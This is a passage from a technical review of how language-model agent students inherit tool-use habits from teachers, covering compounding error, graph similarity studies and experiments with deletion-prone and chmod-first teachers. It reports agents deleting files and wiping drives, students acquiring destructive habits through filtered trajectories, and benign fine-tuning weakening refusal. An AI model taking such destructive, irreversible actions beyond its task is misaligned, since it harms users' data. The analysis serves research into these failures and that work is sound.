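Such a shift arises because behavioral cloning trains a student on the teacher's histories, while the deployed student has to continue its own. Suppose the cleanup student deletes a file first and then, out of habit, calls `stat_file` to inspect it. The call returns an error because the file is gone. No recording contains that error, so the training data do not determine what the student does next. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias in text generation and covariate shift in imitation learning.

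The classical analysis considers a run of $T$ calls. Suppose that the student has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a wrong call after any history the teacher could have produced. In the worst case, one wrong call takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later call is wrong too. The expected number of wrong calls is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

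At an error rate of 1%, this comes to 2.1 wrong calls in a run of 20 and 8.2 in a run of 40. A student that always recovered immediately would average 0.2 and 0.4.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes how DAgger (dataset aggregation) reduces this quadratic growth to linear. The developer lets the student take part in generating runs, records what the teacher would have done at each point, adds those actions to the training data and retrains the student. The linear bound requires a teacher that can supply these actions and a student that can learn them well. It also assumes that a single mistake does limited damage, which may not hold if the agent deletes a file that has no backup.

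The quadratic bound is a worst case, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that ordinary cloning can do better. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a student trained with the usual logarithmic loss, it proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much the student's complete runs differ from the teacher's. On the right, $n$ is the number of recordings and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could learn, which must include the teacher's. Run length does not appear, although $|\Pi|$ can grow with it if the student needs a separate rule for each step.

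This guarantee covers only tasks like those in the recordings. The student that ignores the date behaves exactly like its teacher on abandoned exports, so the distance between them is zero for runs of any length, but the student will still delete a file that someone opened yesterday.

Compounding error seems to affect language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) represented agents' trajectories as points in a mathematical space and found that covariate shift grew worse during a run. Its remedy is to have the student begin a run and the expert finish it. The resulting recordings can show what to do after a sequence of calls that the expert would never have made.

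### Why agents still need the history

Hiding earlier calls from the student would prevent it from copying them but would also remove information the student needs. Even in Wen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary clones did better on five of the six tasks when they saw two time steps than when they saw one.

In *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs*, Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta (2026) tested how much earlier tool calls help a model predict the next one. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on API-Bank, a collection of dialogues with calls to software services. One version's input included the earlier calls and their results, and the other's omitted them. The model produced exactly the right call 56.9% of the time with this history and 39.2% without it. Across 440 test examples, it chose the wrong tool 12 times with the history and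 102 times without it.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers trained each version only once, and they trained the version with the history on 25% more tokens. That version also produced 101 outputs with no readable call, compared with 45 for the other, and some of those might otherwise have counted as wrong tools. More importantly, the model was tested on predicting the next call after a recorded history. A model that only copied familiar sequences of calls would also do well on such a test, because the names of the earlier calls help to predict the next one. The study shows that the history is useful, but not whether the model used the results of the earlier calls or just the sequence of names.

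Evidence from prompted models is also mixed. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 with expert demonstrations of games and other tasks in their prompts. The models tended to repeat actions, and in one Atari game they held down the fire button, even though holding it down fires only one shot. Yet showing the models their own previous actions mostly improved their scores.

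### Tests of copying in language-model agents

There is little direct evidence that language-model agents learn from demonstrations to make tool calls in a set order regardless of the current state. The clearest test would be to train a student model on a fixed sequence, then change a tool's result mid-run and see whether the next call changes. The closest recent studies measure related tendencies.

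Tool calls are predictable enough that copying earlier sequences could be a useful shortcut. Jia and Li (2025), in *AutoTool*, recorded 6,014 calls by a prompted agent in a text-based science simulation. Knowing the previous two calls reduced the uncertainty about the next one from 3.50 bits to 1.93 bits. Some of this predictability must come from tasks that require calls in a certain order. Jia and Li used the predictability to build a system that often makes the likely next call without running the language model. In one household task, after the agent walked to a sink basin, the system tried to open it because "open" had often followed "go to" in earlier runs, but the basin had no door or lid.

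*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) separated the effect of a call's text from the effect of its result. The study gave six small prompted models a failed call followed by an error message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement. Seeing the failed call and its error raised the models' average probability of choosing that call from four candidates from 0.06 to 0.54. The call's text accounted for 83% of this effect. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models within a family copied less. Gumaan did not train the models on demonstrations, so their tendency to repeat the call came from earlier training.

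Larger prompted models can have similar trouble. Wan, Cao and colleagues found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) that Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 across eight environments with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. They attribute this to models imitating their own earlier responses. But GPT-4o-mini did better on household tasks with the full history, scoring 62.0 against 52.5. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), models' final answers were about as similar to their previous responses whether the earlier conversation had been good or bad.

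Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing trained agents in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 recordings of DeepSeek-V3.2 using a command line. After an error, the base model repeated exactly the same command 40.5% of the time. Ordinary behavioral cloning raised this to 55.5%, and the rate was 75.9% in a student trained on commands paired with the wrong terminal output. This fits the idea that a student learns to ignore results that don't help it predict anything, though the experiment was not designed to test that. Reinforcement learning after ordinary cloning reduced the rate to 0.7%.

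These figures measure repetition, not the order of different calls. They also don't show that the students inherited the habit. Showing that would require comparing the students' rate of repeating failed commands with DeepSeek-V3.2's own rate, and with the rate of students trained on a teacher that rarely repeated them.

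## Habits that students take from ordinary teachers

Two studies compare students with ordinary teachers, meaning models that were not trained to have an unusual trait. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, fine-tuned a student on runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared its tool use before and after. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared a published coding model with the older Claude model that had taught it.

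### Turning a run into a graph

Yang and colleagues wanted to separate what a task requires from what a model tends to do. They represent each run as a graph whose nodes are tool calls. A dependency edge joins two calls when the later one uses a value that the earlier one returned. A sequential edge joins neighboring calls when the later one has no such dependency. To identify dependency edges, a program finds candidates by matching text, and a language model then judges whether the value came from the earlier call rather than from the user. This judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of 50 sampled edges.

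In the cleanup run, `list_files` has dependency edges to both lookups, the move, and the deletion, because they all use file names from the listing. `make_folder` doesn't use any earlier result, so it has only a sequential edge from the lookup just before it.

Next, they sort the tools. A tool is mandatory for task $t$ if every model that completed the task used it:

$$\text{Mandatory}_t = \bigcap_{M \in \mathcal{M}_t^*} \text{Tools}(M, t)$$

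Here $\mathcal{M}_t^*$ is the set of models that succeeded. A tool that only some of them used is optional. For example, every model has to call `cancel_reservation` to cancel a flight, but only some also call `get_reservation_details` to double-check. The optional-tool score is the share of optional tools that two models either both use or both skip. Counting all tools instead raised agreement between other companies' models and Claude by an average of 12.2 percentage points, because the score then included calls that every successful run contains.

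This rule can misclassify a habit that all the models share. If every successful model double-checks the reservation, the rule counts the check as mandatory even though the task would succeed without it. The rule also classifies tools, not their order, so it doesn't distinguish an order the task requires from one that could vary.

Order enters through the sequential score. Yang and colleagues divide tools into reads, which only fetch information, and writes, which change something. They then compute three rates for each run:

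$$r_{\text{verify}} = \frac{\text{writes followed at once by a read}}{\text{writes}}, \qquad r_{\text{confirm}} = \frac{\text{writes preceded at once by a read}}{\text{writes}}$$

$$r_{\text{retry}} = \frac{\text{errors followed by the same tool again}}{\text{errors}}$$

The cleanup run has three writes (making the folder, moving a file and deleting a file). Only the first comes right after a read, and none comes right before one, so the rates are 0, 1/3 and 0. The agent looked up `export_a.tmp` four steps before deleting it, but that lookup doesn't count because the score only measures habits between neighboring calls. The score can therefore miss an agent that does all its checking first.

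For each task, the sequential score is the cosine similarity of the two models' sets of rates, which depends on the rates' proportions and not their size. In a run with ten writes, an agent that rereads after every write and an agent that rereads after only one would match perfectly if they had no other habits. This problem goes away on a task with a single write, because the rates can only be 0 or 1, but then one difference lowers the score a lot. If two agents both check before the write and only one also checks after it, they score 0.71.

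A third score compares how the models reuse outputs. It combines the share of calls that use an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of reused results that go into more than one later call. Action Graph Similarity is the average of the three scores.

### What 200 Claude runs changed

For the controlled experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. DeepSeek-R1, whose runs the student never saw, served as a control. Getting better at the tasks should make the student resemble both models, so a shift mainly toward Claude would suggest that it had picked up Claude's preferences.

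| Score | With Claude, before | With Claude, after | With R1, before | With R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Sequential | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Output reuse | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The average of the new scores rose toward Claude and fell toward R1. A generic measure, based on how many edits turn one graph into the other, rose almost equally toward both (by 0.23 and 0.20). So the new scores detected something specific to Claude that the generic measure missed.

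The student's checking and retrying looked more like R1's than Claude's before training, but more like Claude's afterwards. This reversal is the study's best evidence that a student takes on its teacher's local ordering habits. When Yang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of two other models, the sequential scores moved by at most 0.025, so the student's 0.08 rise in similarity to Claude is probably more than sampling noise. But the student moved further away from R1 (by 0.14) than toward Claude, and moving away from R1 doesn't by itself show that it copied Claude.

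The student also remained far from its teacher, Claude, with a sequential score of 0.58. In a comparison of 18 models on a broader mix of tasks, the lowest sequential score with Claude was 0.62. The student therefore ordered its checks less like Claude than models that may never have been trained on Claude's runs. The student was a small, older model, and its mistakes may have hidden some of what it learned.

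About two thirds of the rise in the average comes from output reuse, where the student reached 0.99. Yang and colleagues conclude that it replicated nearly all of Claude's dependency patterns, but the formula can also give a score this high to agents with different patterns. Chain length is a whole number that can reach 3 or 4, while the other two features never exceed 1, so chain length largely determines the cosine similarity. Suppose one agent reuses results in half its calls, with chains of length 2 and no result used twice. Another reuses results in all its calls, has chains of length 4 and uses half of its reused results more than once. Their similarity is still 0.99. The score drops sharply only when one agent passes no data between calls, because the similarity is then set to 0. The untrained student may often have passed no data, and fine-tuning may have taught it to chain calls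 at all, which would also explain why its score with R1 rose by 0.16.

A second student trained on R1's runs would show more directly whether the changes depend on the teacher. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *WorkFactory*, but for how much agents do, not the order in which they do it. They had two models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, work through the same 30,000 professional tasks. They then trained one copy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of recordings and tested both students on 220 other tasks.

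| | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's tool calls per task | 65.8 | 44.9 |
| Student's tool calls per task | 110.4 | 66.0 |
| Teacher's reasoning tokens per task | 48,127 | 48,368 |
| Student's reasoning tokens per task | 79,076 | 61,723 |

The student whose teacher made more tool calls also made more calls itself, on tasks neither student had trained on. Since the students began as the same model, the recordings must account for the difference. Imitation does not explain all of it, however. The teachers wrote almost the same amount of reasoning, yet the amounts their students wrote differed by more than a quarter. GLM's student also did much better work, with a rating of 1483 against the other's 1248, and a more capable agent may continue with tasks that a weaker one would abandon.

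The amount of training data also mattered. In another experiment with GLM's recordings, Zeng and colleagues found that the same Qwen model averaged 25 turns per task before training, 163 after training on 2,000 tasks, and 86 after training on 110,000. An evaluator who tested only the student trained on 2,000 tasks would have misjudged how persistent its teacher was.

### Kimi-K2's resemblance to Claude

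Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of distillation in models whose training they knew little about. They compared 18 models from eight companies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 150 airline, retail and telecom tasks. The closest non-Anthropic model was the reasoning version of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, at 82.7%. It matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of optional tools and scored 94.7% on output reuse, both slightly higher than the figures for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 (81.0% and 93.7%).

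In one retail task, Claude and Kimi-K2 both began by looking up the customer by email, which the task didn't require. GPT-5 skipped that step and looked up the customer by name and postal code. Claude and Kimi-K2 chose the same tool, but that is little evidence of how the models would order a fixed set of calls.

On the sequential score, Kimi-K2 is unremarkable. It got 70.8%, sixth among the 16 models from other companies, while GPT-4.1 led them with 74.6%. Splitting the tasks by outcome gives a more complicated picture:

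| Sequential score | Kimi-K2 and Claude | GPT-5 and Claude | Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Both fail | 0.829 | 0.680 | 0.583 |
| Only one succeeds | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.633 |

When both models complete the task, GPT-5 matches Claude slightly better than Kimi-K2 does. Yang and colleagues note that successful runs often follow similar paths, which limits how much the models can differ. When both fail, Kimi-K2 is much closer to Claude, which they attribute to shared ways of handling errors. This could be a real inherited habit, but it is one of nine comparisons, and when only one model succeeds, Kimi-K2 is closer to GPT-5 than to Claude.

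Yang and colleagues interpret the overall resemblance as a sign that Kimi-K2 inherited behavior from Claude. To check that the models weren't all just converging on the same solutions, they repeated part of the analysis with GPT-5 as the reference. Kimi-K2 was 5.8 percentage points more similar to Claude than to GPT-5. However, all eight models in this check were more similar to Claude. The difference was even larger for DeepSeek-R1, at 7.7 points, although R1 came out months before Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 may simply behave differently from the other models.

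Agreement on optional tools can also change a lot without distillation. ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 agreed with Claude on 76.9% of optional tools at its medium reasoning setting and 68.5% at its high setting. This 8.4-point gap is larger than Kimi-K2's 2.2-point lead over the runner-up, GLM-4.6. In a small test on 14 tasks, a scaffold with instructions to combine actions and use efficient tools raised the agreement between GPT-5 and Claude from 0.21 to 0.76.

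To gauge how similar models with shared training are, Yang and colleagues compared two pairs of models from the same company, which scored about 87% overall, with a pair from different companies, which scored 81.1%. Three pairs are too few to establish how similar unrelated models usually are. The scores also don't show whether Kimi-K2 resembles Claude because it trained on Claude's outputs, because both companies trained on similar tasks, or because both models learned from some of the same public data.

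### Recognizing an agent by its procedure

Inheritance is easier to detect if agents have distinctive habits. Oderinwale tested whether they do, using public logs of ten agents trying to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark. Oderinwale translated every run into common actions such as `read_file`, `edit` and `run_test`, then repeatedly merged the most frequent pair of neighboring actions into a single unit until there were 192 units. Because a unit can be a short sequence of actions, counts of units contain some information about order.

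A classifier trained on these records correctly identified the agent behind an unseen run 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. Accuracy barely changed when no task appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier was not just recognizing tasks.

Some of this accuracy comes from scaffolds rather than models. Agentless, for example, takes its model through the same 13 steps on every task, and Oderinwale found such agents almost perfectly identifiable. Agents that choose their own steps can be much harder to distinguish. The classifier did poorly on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which both ran in the SWE-agent scaffold.

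Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness*, avoided this problem by comparing models within one scaffold at a time. They gave 24 newer models the same small coding tasks and correctly identified which model produced a run 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the scaffold. One task asked for a fix to a function that mishandled blank text. In the runs they show, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied without checking the change, while Kimi K2.7 reread the file before replying and MiniMax M3 ran the unit tests. The organization of the run supplied about 28% of the evidence for the identifications, and the rest came from other features, such as the choice of commands and the wording of messages.

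Fewer habits persist across different kinds of work. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed runs by 80 models in 50 scaffolds and adjusted for the effects of task and scaffold. Of 211 measures of what agents do, including how often one type of behavior follows another, only 31 were stable, consistent across tasks and different enough between models to count as traits. Of 107 measures of wording, 48 passed the same tests. A model may therefore be easy to recognize on one benchmark by a sequence of actions that it doesn't use elsewhere.

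Oderinwale also tried to predict each agent's next action. The predictions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent were right 50% of the time, compared with 18% for a simple baseline. For Claude 4, the figures were 61% and 51%. This gain is small because Claude 4's actions are easy to guess, since 60% of its transitions are from one file read to another. Accuracy was only 82% even for Agentless, which follows fixed steps.

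Some of this predictability arises because the task requires certain calls to come before others, as with the calls that Jia and Li recorded. The prediction results also leave out the one agent known to be a student of another, so they provide no evidence about whether students inherit their teachers' habits.

Edit streaks (five or more edits in a row) are closer to an ordering habit, because an agent can usually stop and run a test between edits. DeepSeek-V3 in the Moatless scaffold had such a streak in 43% of its runs. It failed 80% of those runs and 59% of the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26% of tasks without a streak and 11% with one. Streaks may not cause the failures, since a hard bug could easily lead to both.

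If a developer kept only the Moatless agent's successful runs to train a student, about 27% of the training runs would still contain a streak, down from 43%.

### A coding student and its Claude teacher

The known student in Oderinwale's data is SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters that learned from runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To compare agents, the study uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their frequencies of action units:

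$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p) - \frac{1}{2}H(q)$$

$H$ is entropy in bits. The divergence is 0 if two agents use every unit equally often and 1 if they share no units. The divergence between student and teacher was 0.250, the lowest of any pair. It was 0.518 for models of the same family but different generations, and 0.533 for the same model in two scaffolds.

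The student and teacher both ran in SWE-agent, which could have made them look alike. The 0.533 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent and the same model in Agentless shows how much a scaffold can matter, though it is an extreme case because the model chooses its own steps in SWE-agent and follows fixed ones in Agentless. But a shared scaffold can't be the whole explanation for the 0.250, because seven of the ten agents ran in SWE-agent, and the student and its teacher were closer than any other two of those seven.

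A student may also resemble its teacher because both used the same scaffold or instructions, and this is harder to rule out. Oderinwale found that agents from similar release periods behave alike, and in SWE-agent, behavior changes abruptly between the older and newer agents. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 searched or read at least twice before their first edit in 97% or more of their runs, while the four older models did so in 19% to 36%. Better models could explain this change, but so could a revised scaffold or new instructions.

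The comparison also leaves out how far the original Qwen2.5 model diverged from Claude in the same scaffold. If that divergence was already 0.3, fine-tuning changed little. The tasks differ too, since the analysis covers 498 runs by the student and 284 by the teacher.

The transition that most distinguished the teacher from the other agents, creating a file and then running a test, was also the one that most distinguished the student. The teacher used it 9.7 times as often as the baseline, and the student 6.0 times as often. It made up 2.9% of the teacher's transitions, or about one per run, and 2.3% of the student's.

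This sequence looks inherited, but two other pairs of agents also share a signature transition, and neither pair is a known case of distillation. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both stand out for creating a file and then editing it, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both stand out for running a test and then editing. The models in each pair come from rival companies.

Creating a file and then running it is also a common way to work on a bug. In Anthropic's walkthrough of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a SWE-bench task, the model writes a script to reproduce the bug and then runs it, using Anthropic's own scaffold. A script has to exist before it can run, so the student may have learned only the choice to write one, not the order of the two steps. If SWE-agent's instructions suggest writing a script, even that choice might not come from the teacher.

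The entropy of the student's actions was 0.41 bits lower than the teacher's, so the student relied more heavily on a few units. This is a little surprising, because Zucchet and Linderman's result implies that supervised training should leave an imperfect student more random than its teacher. But their result concerns the choice of each token, and a student can be uncertain at every step and still take the same few actions most of the time.

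Getting stuck could also produce an ordering habit. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that more than 25% of SWE-agent-LM-32B's runs contained a repetitive sequence of at least ten actions, typically displaying one part of a file after another instead of searching it. For its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was under 4%, so the student can't have learned this strong habit simply by matching its teacher's frequencies. The habit resembles the repetition that Zhang and colleagues saw increase after behavioral cloning.

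The evidence is thin for Oderinwale's suggestion that imitating the teacher's procedure might help a student succeed. The student's runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures when it solved a task and 19.3% when it failed. A gap this small could easily be chance, or it could arise because both models work in a more standard way on easy bugs.

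## Experiments with deletion-prone and chmod-first teachers

A student may resemble its teacher because it inherited the teacher's habits, or because the two share a scaffold, a set of instructions or some training data. One way to separate these explanations is to deliberately give a teacher an unusual habit and check whether its students acquire it. Dang and colleagues did this in April 2026 with two habits, choosing to delete things and using `chmod` first. They filtered the recordings so that the students never saw the habit being tested.

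Deletion is a realistic habit to study. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and 39% involved deletion. Some agents wiped entire drives. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described at least partly permanent loss.

Dang and colleagues have since revised their paper, and the main result is now much smaller. They first reported that students with 8 billion parameters chose deletion on all 20 test tasks, compared with 5% for the original model. In the revision, the students choose deletion first 35.5% of the time and the original model 1.2%. The revision also withdraws two of the earlier claims. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still gives the old figures, so the 100% result is likely to keep circulating.

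### From a biased teacher to an ambiguous task

The deletion experiment has five steps:

1. Dang and colleagues fine-tune a teacher on 150 tasks for which deletion is the right answer, such as purging expired database records. Two passes over this data were enough to make the teacher choose deletion more than 80% of the time. Three or more passes damaged the model.
2. The teacher works through a separate set of safe tasks, such as listing directories, searching for users and writing reports. It has tools for searching, listing and reading, but none for deleting.
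3. A filter discards every trajectory that contains a word such as "delete", "remove", "purge" or "terminate". It drops the whole trajectory, not just the word.
4. A student trains on the trajectories that remain.
5. The student faces ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file or an account that broke the terms of service. Deletion is available, but the task doesn't ask for it.

Matching the teacher's frequencies can't explain this kind of transfer. The recordings contain no deletions, and the teacher had no deletion tool to leave unused, so the loss never compares deletion with an alternative. If the student deletes more often after training, it must have generalized from something else in the recordings. Researchers call this subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through seemingly unrelated data.

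The original design lists these actions for the test:

| Destructive | Neutral |
|---|---|
| `delete_file` | `archive` |
| `remove_user` | `suspend` |
| `terminate_account` | `flag_for_review` |
| `purge_data` | `send_notification` |
| | `create_backup` |

An agent that chose at random from these nine actions would pick a destructive one 44% of the time. If training damaged a student so that it chose more or less at random, it could therefore look strongly biased toward deletion. With five more harmless options, the random rate would fall to 29%. Deletion rates from different sets of actions are therefore not comparable, and a single rate means little without a control student that has gone through similar training.

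The score counts only the first substantive action, so it measures which kind of action the agent prefers when it acts, but not whether it looked before acting.

### Why harmless training also raised deletion

The study's original control was a student whose teacher had trained on random benign tasks. This student chose deletion on five of the 20 tasks (25%), compared with one (5%) for the original model. A gap this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Dang and colleagues took it as a sign that distillation slightly weakens a model's caution. The result was still awkward, because they had said in advance that they would count transfer as confirmed only if the control stayed close to the original model.

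The rise persists in the revision. In single-turn tests, benign students choose a destructive action 16.4% and 6.9% of the time, although nobody trained their teachers to delete anything. Dang and colleagues explain that these students had learned to commit to one action immediately.

A simple decomposition shows how this could raise the deletion rate without any new preference for deletion:

$$P(\text{delete}) = P(\text{commit}) \times P(\text{delete} \mid \text{commit})$$

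Suppose the original model usually responds to a vague task by asking for details or proposing to look around, and acts only 10% of the time. If 12% of those actions are deletions, its overall deletion rate is 1.2%. Now suppose it is trained on recordings in which the agent always acts immediately. If the student acts every time and 12% of its actions are still deletions, its deletion rate is 12%, ten times as high.

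The remedy is to let the agent inspect things without using up its turn. A cautious model can then look first and still choose an action, so a difference in haste matters less. When Dang and colleagues did this, the benign students' excess nearly vanished.

They also compared the deletion-prone teacher's student with a format-matched control, whose teacher had trained on the same tasks in the same format but without the deletion habit. This comparison is stricter than one with a teacher trained on random tasks, because that teacher may also differ in answer length, plan layout and how soon it acts. With free inspection, the deletion-prone teacher's student was still 20.0 percentage points above the control.

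That 20-point gap is the study's best estimate of how much the teacher's deletion habit contributed. In the single-turn test, the gap from the original model is 34.3 points, but some of that is haste that any student might learn from similar recordings. The gap from the benign students, whose rate in that test is 16.4%, is 19.1 points.

The benign students' tendency to commit at once is arguably closer to an ordering habit than the preference for deletion is, because it means skipping an optional preparatory call. The students seem to have learned this from the form of the demonstrations, not from any unusual trait of the teacher. But the habit depended heavily on the test, and it mostly disappeared when the students could look first without penalty.

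Training on harmless agent data has had similar side effects elsewhere. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained several models on ordinary web navigation and coding tasks. After the web training, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 61.9% of a set of harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%, and refused 7.9%, down from 31.8%. Part of the increase in harmful tasks carried out came from the model getting better at using websites, as its success on ordinary web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%. That improvement doesn't explain the drop in refusals as easily. Refusals didn't drop in every model, though. Qwen2.5-7B refused 12.7% of the harmful web tasks after training, up from 3.2%, even though it also carried out far more of them.

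Hahm and colleagues traced much of the change to the first few words of a response. After fine-tuning, Llama was much more likely to open with words that begin carrying out a task. When they forced its responses to start with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. This is consistent with the idea that a student can learn to start acting immediately, whatever the request.

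The same problem affects tests that forbid deletion. An agent that deletes a file anyway may have inherited a preference strong enough to override the instruction, or agent training may have made it less restrained in general. Neither is an ordering habit, because the instruction rules out deletion. Distinguishing between these explanations also requires a format-matched control.

The choice of benign data also affects refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many harmless datasets. Training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 models fine-tuned with LoRA. Training on narrower tasks mostly changed refusal by no more than a few points. A control teacher trained on different material could therefore make the effect of a deletion-prone teacher look larger or smaller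 than it is.

### The chmod-first students

In the second experiment, the agent writes its own commands in Bash, a Unix shell, instead of choosing from a menu. Dang and colleagues trained teachers to use `chmod` as their first permission-related command, then filtered the recordings and trained students as before. The test again has 20 tasks.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher chmod-first | Student's model before training | Student after training |
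|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 100% | 5% | 30% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 95% | 0% | 45% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 80% | 10% | 15% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 8B, benign tasks | Llama 8B | 0% | 5% | 5% |

The larger teacher passed on some of its preference to all three of its students. The smaller teacher passed on little or nothing, and its 8-billion-parameter student did not change. Dang and colleagues suggest that a larger teacher is better at embedding its habits in a trajectory. However, the smaller teacher's preferences were also weaker (80% and 85%), so the table doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's size from that of the strength of its preference. The weaker preference seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a teacher at 95% raised its student by 45 points while one at 85% had no effect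 on its student.

The number of trials is unclear, which affects how much one can conclude from the table. The table's caption in the revised paper describes one pass over the 20 tasks, but the standard errors are about what 60 trials would give. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 trials. With 60 trials, only about a third of the possible rates are multiples of 5%.

If the 8-billion-parameter student of the larger teacher had 20 trials, it rose from one task to six. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. With 60 independent trials, that chance would be roughly 0.1%. The rises to 55% and 45% are hard to attribute to chance with either number of trials. These calculations account only for variation among trials of a given student, not for how much the result would change if one trained the student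 again.

The transfer from Llama to Qwen in the `chmod` experiment is surprising because subliminal learning usually requires a teacher and student built from the same model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student based on the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% in their strongest setup. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. The `chmod` result suggests that the recordings contained patterns that a different model could also pick up. This is plausible because agent trajectories are much closer to the tested behavior than answers to unrelated questions are to counting letters.

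The three original models used `chmod` first on at most 10% of the test tasks, which is surprising because the tasks are about incorrect access settings and `chmod` is the standard command for changing them. The models may have preferred another command, or they may often have inspected the file and changed nothing. The chmod-first rate doesn't show which, because it is a share of all tasks. A student could therefore raise its rate by becoming more willing to change permissions, without coming to prefer `chmod` over other commands. Counting only the tasks on which the agent issued some permission-changing command would test this. The benign student's rate of 5% is mild evidence that greater willingness isn't the explanation, since general haste would probably have raised its rate too.

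The score also doesn't depend on what the command does, so a restrictive `chmod 640` and a permissive `chmod 777` count equally as chmod-first. `chmod 640 report.csv` lets the owner read and write the file, lets the group read it and excludes everyone else. Each digit is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing (*chmod(1)*). Among the alternatives, `chattr` changes file attributes rather than permission bits (*chattr(1)*).

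Dang and colleagues describe the habit as a preference ordering, meaning which valid command the agent tries first. This differs from the order in which it runs a fixed set of commands. Suppose a file has both the wrong owner and the wrong permissions. One agent runs `chmod` and then `chown`, a second runs `chown` and then `chmod`, and a third runs `chmod` and stops. The first and second agents differ only in order. But the first and third agents get the same score, although only the first fixed the owner. To measure order, one would have to give agents tasks that need both commands and calculate the precedence share.

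### When the agents carry out their choices

Naming a destructive action in a test is less serious than carrying it out, so Dang and colleagues also let the agents execute their calls over whole episodes. The biased students' episodes ended in destruction 33.9% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the baseline.

The students' rate is close to their 35.5% in the first-choice test, while the baseline's is about five times its 1.2%. A higher baseline is expected because an episode gives an agent several chances to delete something. The students' lead over the baseline shrinks from 34.3 to 27.5 points but is still large, which is evidence that the preference affects what the students do and not just how they answer a question about it.

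The episodes don't isolate the order of inspection and deletion either, because an episode that ends in destruction counts the same whether the agent read the file first, afterward or not at all. A test for deletion before inspection would need to record whether a relevant lookup came before each deletion, and compare students that deleted about equally often.

The effect was much harder to find on Terminal-Bench, an established benchmark, where Dang and colleagues found it on only 2 of the 26 tasks they used. The full benchmark has 89 tasks, which people wrote and checked by hand, in areas such as software engineering and system administration. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having its own isolated environment and tests that check whether the agent completed it.

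The low count on Terminal-Bench doesn't contradict the other results. A task such as compiling a program has a definite goal, and deleting files rarely helps to reach it. Ambiguous tasks leave more room for a preference to show, and Dang and colleagues wrote theirs so that deletion would always be plausible. Those tasks are better for detecting whether a habit exists, while Terminal-Bench gives a better idea of how often it would matter in well-specified work. But people often give agents vague instructions, so the low count is only partly reassuring.

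### Three students with very different habits

The average of 35.5% comes from three students, which chose deletion 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. They were trained by the same method with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in an experiment. All three were well above the 1.2% baseline, but they vary so much that the average is a poor guide to what a fourth student would do.

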